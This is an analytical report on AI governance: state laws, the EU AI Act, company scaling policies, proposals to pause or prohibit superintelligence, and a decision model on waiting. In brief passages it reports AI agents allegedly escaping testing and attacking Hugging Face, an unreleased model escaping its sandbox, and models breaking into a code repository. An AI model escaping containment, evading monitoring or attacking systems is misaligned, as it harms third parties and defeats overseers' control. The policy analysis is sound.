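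California's SB 53 does not allow the state to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. It could therefore seek a fine if a developer broke a promise in its framework to halt training, but the developer may rewrite that promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

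New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

California and New York both came close to a stronger rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and paid too little attention to how people would use them. New York's legislature approved a similar prohibition in June 2025, but it was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Both bills let developers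 judge the risk first, but the state could have challenged their judgement in court. Under the laws the two states eventually enacted, a company may release a model it considers very dangerous if it has followed its own framework and reported honestly.

Newsom's objection to measuring size looks stronger now than it did then. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's duty to report on each frontier model may therefore not apply to some of the most capable ones, depending on how regulators count the computing used for earlier models.

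California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The state alleges that in July hundreds of agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for more than two days. The alleged harm happened during development, and California has no regulator that could have refused permission at that stage.

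### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refuses some uses of AI outright. As adopted, Article 5 bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly without justification
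- predicting that somebody will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack and tracing suspects in serious crimes

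The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

The EU AI Act's eight prohibitions apply only to deployment. They forbid people to sell, supply or use certain systems, but exempt research and development that takes place before a product reaches the market. A European laboratory may therefore build a system that reads office workers' emotions, although nobody may sell it to an employer for that purpose. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

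Legislators made these decisions without waiting for an assessment body to recommend them. Few European businesses depended on most of the practices, so legislators could act before lock-in. Face databases were an exception, because Clearview AI, an American company, had already collected billions of pictures and sold its service to police forces.

The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. None of the other bodies has a comparable standing duty to consider what people should not be allowed to deploy. The list can also grow. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Commission opened an investigation under its law on online platforms because Article 5 did not clearly cover this, and EU legislators later agreed to add systems that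 make such images without consent to the list. The ban came after the harm, but much sooner than Collingridge might have expected.

### Europe's power over general-purpose models

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Office may therefore hear about a model before its training has finished. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

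These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint outside experts to help. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk if testing has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

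The Commission gained the power to restrict or withdraw a model four months ago and does not appear to have used it. Four months is a short time, because the Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

A European authority can act quickly against an AI system. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company had added privacy notices and age checks. The order was in effect a moratorium with conditions that OpenAI could meet. It was based on privacy law, so the regulator did not need to decide whether ChatGPT should exist.

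Article 93 has a similar limit. A developer that had to withdraw a model from the EU could keep it and sell it elsewhere, and the Commission has no express power to order a company in California to stop training. The Commission might still influence training indirectly, because few companies would spend billions on a model they expected to be barred from one of the world's largest markets.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, so the condition covers training as well as release. The developer writes the criteria and makes the first judgement, but the AI Office can read the reasoning and disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, have signed the chapter since July 2025, while Meta refused.

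| Body or law | May it ask whether a capability should exist? | When its work or duties begin | Where its information comes from | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing forbids it, but its job is testing | Usually around release | Companies, voluntarily | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing forbids it, but its job is testing | Usually around release | Companies, voluntarily | Nothing on its own authority |
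| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, for uses to ban and for models sold in the EU | Training, for the largest models | Companies, by law, and its own tests | Sale or use in the EU |
| International AI Safety Report | It can report evidence but not recommend | No fixed stage | Mainly published research | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | The same, for non-military uses only | No fixed stage | Mainly published research | Nothing |
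| California's SB 53 | No | Training, with reports on internal use and release | Developers, by law | Nothing, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much the same, from January 2027 | Developers, by law | Nothing, but the state can seek fines |

### Company thresholds as stage gates

AI companies have promised to refuse things that no government can yet require them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed safety commitments, including a promise not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

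Developers implement the promises through tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains that a developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests for it and uses the result in decisions about development or deployment. In one kind of test, novices with and without access to the model attempt a series of steps that stands in for making a biological weapon, and the developer measures how much more often those with access succeed.

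OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, "high" and "critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

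On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the upper threshold, "critical", in cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The "critical" rating did not mean that OpenAI would keep the model off the market, though the decision to release it may have been consistent with the framework if the company had found adequate safeguards by then.

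OpenAI had also made the framework easier to relax. The 2025 version lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors went ahead. He may be right about a company acting alone, but the new commitment will rarely apply when competitors are close.

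In 2025, Meta and Google DeepMind also made promises, which differed in strength. Meta's February framework required staff to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and they could not reduce the risk. This is a high bar, because a model that only matched a rival's would not uniquely enable an attack. Google DeepMind's September framework required a safety review before the company released a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, and for some risks before large-scale internal use as well. But Google presented many of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work only if others adopted them too.

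Companies have nevertheless withheld models and paused training. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave it to selected organisations to fix their software. Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required this. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment used for testing. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was also slowing the release of new models. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI announced Astra's broad release.

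OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear whether they meant a continuation of the August pause or a new one. Either way, a leading developer stopped building for a time, which many people had thought commercially impossible, and decided for itself when to start again.

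The gates depend on tests that can show a model is not dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that these "if-then" promises rely on accurate evaluations. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the problem has grown. Companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. If a model fails a test that is easier than a real attack, it probably could not help much with the attack. Once models pass nearly all such tests, companies can no longer use them to set that limit, and must rely on safeguards or withhold the model.

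Outside evaluators are starting to get better access. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they did when the Pentagon withheld three chapters of the OTA's 1988 report on missile defence.

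The US government has so far preferred to build on these voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Auditors could then check whether companies kept their promises, but the companies would still have chosen those promises themselves.

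### A common limit on training

Competition was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause, so an agreement among competitors might restore it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" on how good their models may become. Under this moratorium, they would not build past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

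Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text, and in reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for solving problems and behaving well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between.

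OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, and thinks developers might reach it as soon as 2027. Small changes in loss can therefore mean large changes in what a model can do.

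Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains them in some detail.

He first objected that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

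Developers could also cheat easily by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had made the same point two days earlier, using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text very badly.

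Kaplan was most worried that a limit would keep companies from improving pretraining and lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He therefore wants developers to also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after each new model finishes training. During that period, the company would not develop stronger AI using internal models that could advance the frontier. This would be a temporary refusal of internal use of a capability, which release reviews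 do not cover.

Kaplan's criticisms are convincing, but most are reasons to supplement Pachocki's limit, and Larsen and his colleagues also thought the limit would be better than nothing. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the figures directly, and neither of the two OpenAI essays named an outside verifier. Kaplan did suggest independent testers and evaluators inside the companies, and thought that scrutiny by regulators might discourage cheating. Without such checks, each developer would decide for itself whether it had reached the limit and met the condition for crossing it.

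Anthropic does not want a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, calls for slower improvement so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because Amodei thinks developers can build it safely. It proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Refusal is therefore possible in principle, but Anthropic would be judging the safety of a product it sells.

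### The request to pause cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, a US agency reportedly tried to stop a line of AI research before it produced something usable. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

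The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. Any further work was to be left to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

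On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies urged organisations to move to newer, quantum-resistant encryption, which the discoveries do not affect.

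The two companies replied with a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

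They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial leaves some room for doubt, because an agency could ask two companies to pause one kind of research without considering that slowing AI.

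If the NSA did make the request, it probably had no legal power to enforce it. The agency gathers foreign intelligence and sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive networks, but it has no general authority to stop private companies from doing mathematics. The government might have tried export controls or another law, but VandeHei describes only a request. Companies that sell to the government have good reasons to agree to such a request.

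The NSA has relied on consent before. In 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily submit cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The American Council on Education had formed the group at the NSA's suggestion. George Davida, a computer scientist whose patent application the government had briefly kept secret, dissented.

There was a good case for a short pause. Attackers could use a method for breaking encryption as soon as they stole it, while banks, hospitals and governments would need years to replace their systems. The two companies do not expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027, and in 2022 the US government set itself a goal of 2035. The pause could also have had a clear end point, when the most important systems had switched.

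The companies' argument is strongest against a long pause, because other researchers would eventually find the same weaknesses, but a delay of a few months might still have been worthwhile. The public cannot judge whether the companies gave defenders enough time, because the companies have also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies and the government clearly did refuse publication, as both wanted to.

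### Guardrails between Washington and Beijing

American companies will find it hard to keep refusing to build a capability if Chinese companies go ahead, and the reverse is also true. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

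Trump and Xi did not agree on any limit on AI at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

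By November Trump's position had softened. He and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Just before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

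The most specific thing Trump and Xi agreed on was that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement resembles Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both rule out one way of using AI but leave each country free to build any system it likes.

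The presidents reached the understanding on their own authority over foreign policy. They signed no treaty on AI, so the US Senate had nothing to approve and a later president could drop it without asking anyone. Inspectors would also find the understanding very hard to verify. A military could show them a human pressing the button, but they could not easily tell whether that person had time to disagree with the machine.

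## Proposals to halt or prohibit superintelligence

Since 2023, campaigners have asked governments to accept limits on which AI systems they build. They first called for a six-month pause and now call for an indefinite prohibition.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was the first of these proposals to attract wide attention. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, dated the letter 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while AI development in general continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key developers, and to be imposed by governments if the developers did not agree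 quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. OpenAI had kept secret how it trained GPT-4, so a rival could not easily tell whether its own next model would be more powerful. No leading developer paused, and no government intervened.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence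 Ban* (2025). The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. In its own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Between 2023 and 2025, the campaigners changed what they wanted to stop and for how long. The 2023 letter proposed a moratorium on the next round of training, with a minimum length. The 2025 statement is about an end product that nobody has built, and it doesn't specify which steps towards that product should stop. It uses the word "prohibition", but it describes a moratorium that would last until two conditions are met, and it names nobody to judge whether they have been. Switzerland's halt on genetically modified crops shows how one condition could be met without the other. Scientists there found no harm, but the public remained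 opposed and the halt continued. Under the 2025 wording, public opposition could likewise keep superintelligence prohibited.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted one version of such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that could later admit other states. Each member would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to permit activities that bring it materially closer.

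The second promise is more demanding because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to reach superintelligence. The draft therefore limits the number of computing operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
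| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, were trained with roughly four and five times the permitted amount of computation. The prohibition would let people keep using such models but not train new ones.

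Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. The coalition would follow new chips from the factory, while police and intelligence services searched for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need physical access to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one.

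By a rough calculation, the allowed sixteen H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the prohibited level. A single hidden cluster of this size is therefore not much of a threat today, but fifty could reach the prohibited level in about a month if their owners could link them efficiently.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, though Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.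 Researchers could still develop systems for narrow purposes, such as self-driving cars.

If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and raced ahead, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include years of success at making AI systems pursue the intended goals, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The United States and China would control the council, so they would presumably decide when the conditions had been met.

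The draft agreement describes a decision not to build superintelligence much more fully than a typical "do nothing" option does. Scher and colleagues also list the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and the end of the American lead. But they had already decided that a halt was the only acceptable course, and they gave far less space to alternatives such as licensing or a joint international project. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

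### What official bodies have done with the idea

Legislators have debated a halt and introduced bills to impose one, but no official body appears to have worked out the details of a halt the way the German commission did for an energy supply without reactors.

British parliamentarians have discussed superintelligence at some length. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, raised it in the House of Lords in January 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government's position was that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable. Three days later Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, has the whole debate.

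Each speaker had about four minutes. Of the ten who spoke before the minister, five wanted Britain to pursue a moratorium or prohibition, and five thought one unworkable, undesirable or impossible for now. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred Baroness Harding's idea of a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, which could have properly examined the option of not building it. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described the institute's tests of more than 30 models, a fund of over £500 million for AI start-ups and five zones for data centres. She did not discuss the moratorium or the commission.

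The peers mentioned most of the important arguments but analysed none of them. Nobody explained how inspectors might count chips or what Britain would lose from a halt. Five days later, according to Parallel Parliament, government spokesman Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. That would give the government four years to carry out an assessment, but it has not announced one.

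In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group that had also supported Hunt's debate, wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

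That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, but it wanted statutory oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In the Commons, the Welsh nationalist Ben Lake planned to press for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026). These proposals presented ministers with the option of not building a capability, but they did not supply an official study of that option.

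US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, MeriTalk reported. Congress could prolong the pause by failing to fund the agency.

The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence causes a larger problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The best models on sale arguably do that already, so a court might find that Congress had permanently banned existing products. The bill's alternative test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors seem to fear.

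Members of both parties introduced a narrower bill in July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into a large code repository. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government order companies to shut down dangerous systems after they have been built. One sponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Congress does not appear to have commissioned a study of a wider halt for either bill.

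Canadian legislators came closest to considering a halt with the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025. The bill would have let a minister order companies to stop using or supplying a system that threatened serious and imminent harm, but it did not include a general halt on building. In the European Parliament, a dozen members working on the AI Act answered the 2023 letter within weeks. They shared some of its concerns and called for an international summit, but did not take up its proposed pause. Neither parliament seems to have published an analysis of a halt since.

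A court may be the first body that has to consider such a proposal. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings. Unlike a parliamentary debate, the lawsuit could lead to an enforceable order. But the judge would decide whether the five companies had broken state law, not how the country would manage without the technology, and could not bind a developer in China.

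### Objections and replies

Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that he worried less about the West building superintelligence than about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first. His objection applies to a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed and which Scher and colleagues also reject. It also applies, less strongly, to a joint moratorium, which becomes one-sided as soon as a member cheats.

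How much a government would gain by cheating depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Markham expects the first country to build it to take everything. Hunt argued that no country has an interest in losing control of its own weapons and infrastructure. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, a government that understood this would see that it had nothing to gain by building it and good reason to stop, but if somebody can control it, the temptation to cheat is enormous. Governments would have to negotiate without knowing whether it can be controlled.

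Supporters also point to agreements between rivals, such as the chemical weapons ban. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, though he claimed that every country signed within two years. The treaty still worked, but universal agreement on AI within two years is unlikely. Hunt and others cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, a promise that requires nothing of Google until they do.

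Markham also argued that a superintelligence project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. For training, this is doubtful at present. A terrorist group could hardly buy tens of thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them unnoticed. A major power could hide training more easily, especially on a military base where it refuses to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, but AI inspectors would have the added problem that a trained model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto a hard drive.

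Lord Patel, a doctor, told the Lords that delay also harms people, since AI may help researchers understand disease much faster. His example was protein folding, which AlphaFold predicts. AlphaFold is a narrow system of the kind the draft agreement is meant to protect, so this benefit would largely survive a halt, though others might not.

Whether a long halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of those benefits, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a twenty-year halt would lead to about 120 million deaths that could have been prevented. A 10 percent chance of extinction, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, is an expected loss of about 800 million lives, so the halt would be worthwhile if it removed 15 percent of that risk. But if superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, the same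 halt would lead to 1.2 billion preventable deaths, too many to justify it even if it removed the risk completely. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the case for waiting stronger again. People who agree about the risk may therefore still disagree about a long halt, because they differ on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent or how much future people count.

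The British government correctly replied that nobody has settled what superintelligence means. The Future of Life Institute means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, the American bill sets a lower bar, and Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not measure any of these before the system exists. But a law can forbid something measurable instead, as the draft does by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Hunt mentioned a British precedent, the rule that researchers may not keep human embryos beyond 14 days, which does not require anyone to settle when a person begins. However, such a limit forbids many harmless models, and developers may later find dangerous ones below it.

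The hardest objection to answer concerns the power a halt would give two governments to decide who may train a model, keep a register of chips and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave a superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That comparison holds only if those people could control it. If they could not, the danger is extinction, and preventing it is the only justification for the halt's intrusions. Limits on the two governments' authority would help, but the governments would write those limits themselves. They would also keep whatever advanced models they already had, which gives them some reason to prolong the halt for everyone else.

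### What waiting is worth

Some people accept that a halt may become necessary but want to wait for clearer evidence. An example shows when waiting is sensible. Suppose a capability has a 0.9 probability of turning out well, with a value of 10, and a 0.1 probability of turning out badly, with a value of −50. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so a government that had to make a final choice today should build it.

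Suppose the government waits before deciding, which reduces its payoff by 1. With probability q, it learns during the wait how the capability would turn out and builds only in the good case, for an average payoff of 9. If it learns nothing, it builds anyway, for an average payoff of 4. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore −1 + 9q + 4(1 − q) = 3 + 5q. The 5 is the expected loss that a timely warning would prevent.

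However, the warning is useless if the government can no longer refuse. Let L be the probability of lock-in during the wait, meaning that somebody builds the capability whatever the government has learned. In that case the government gets 4, minus 1 for the wait, as if it had learned nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 3 + 5q(1 − L), and it is better than building now only if q(1 − L) exceeds 0.2.

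| Chance of learning the truth (q) | L = 0 | L = 0.3 | L = 0.6 | L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.90 | 7.50 | 6.15 | 4.80 | 3.90 |

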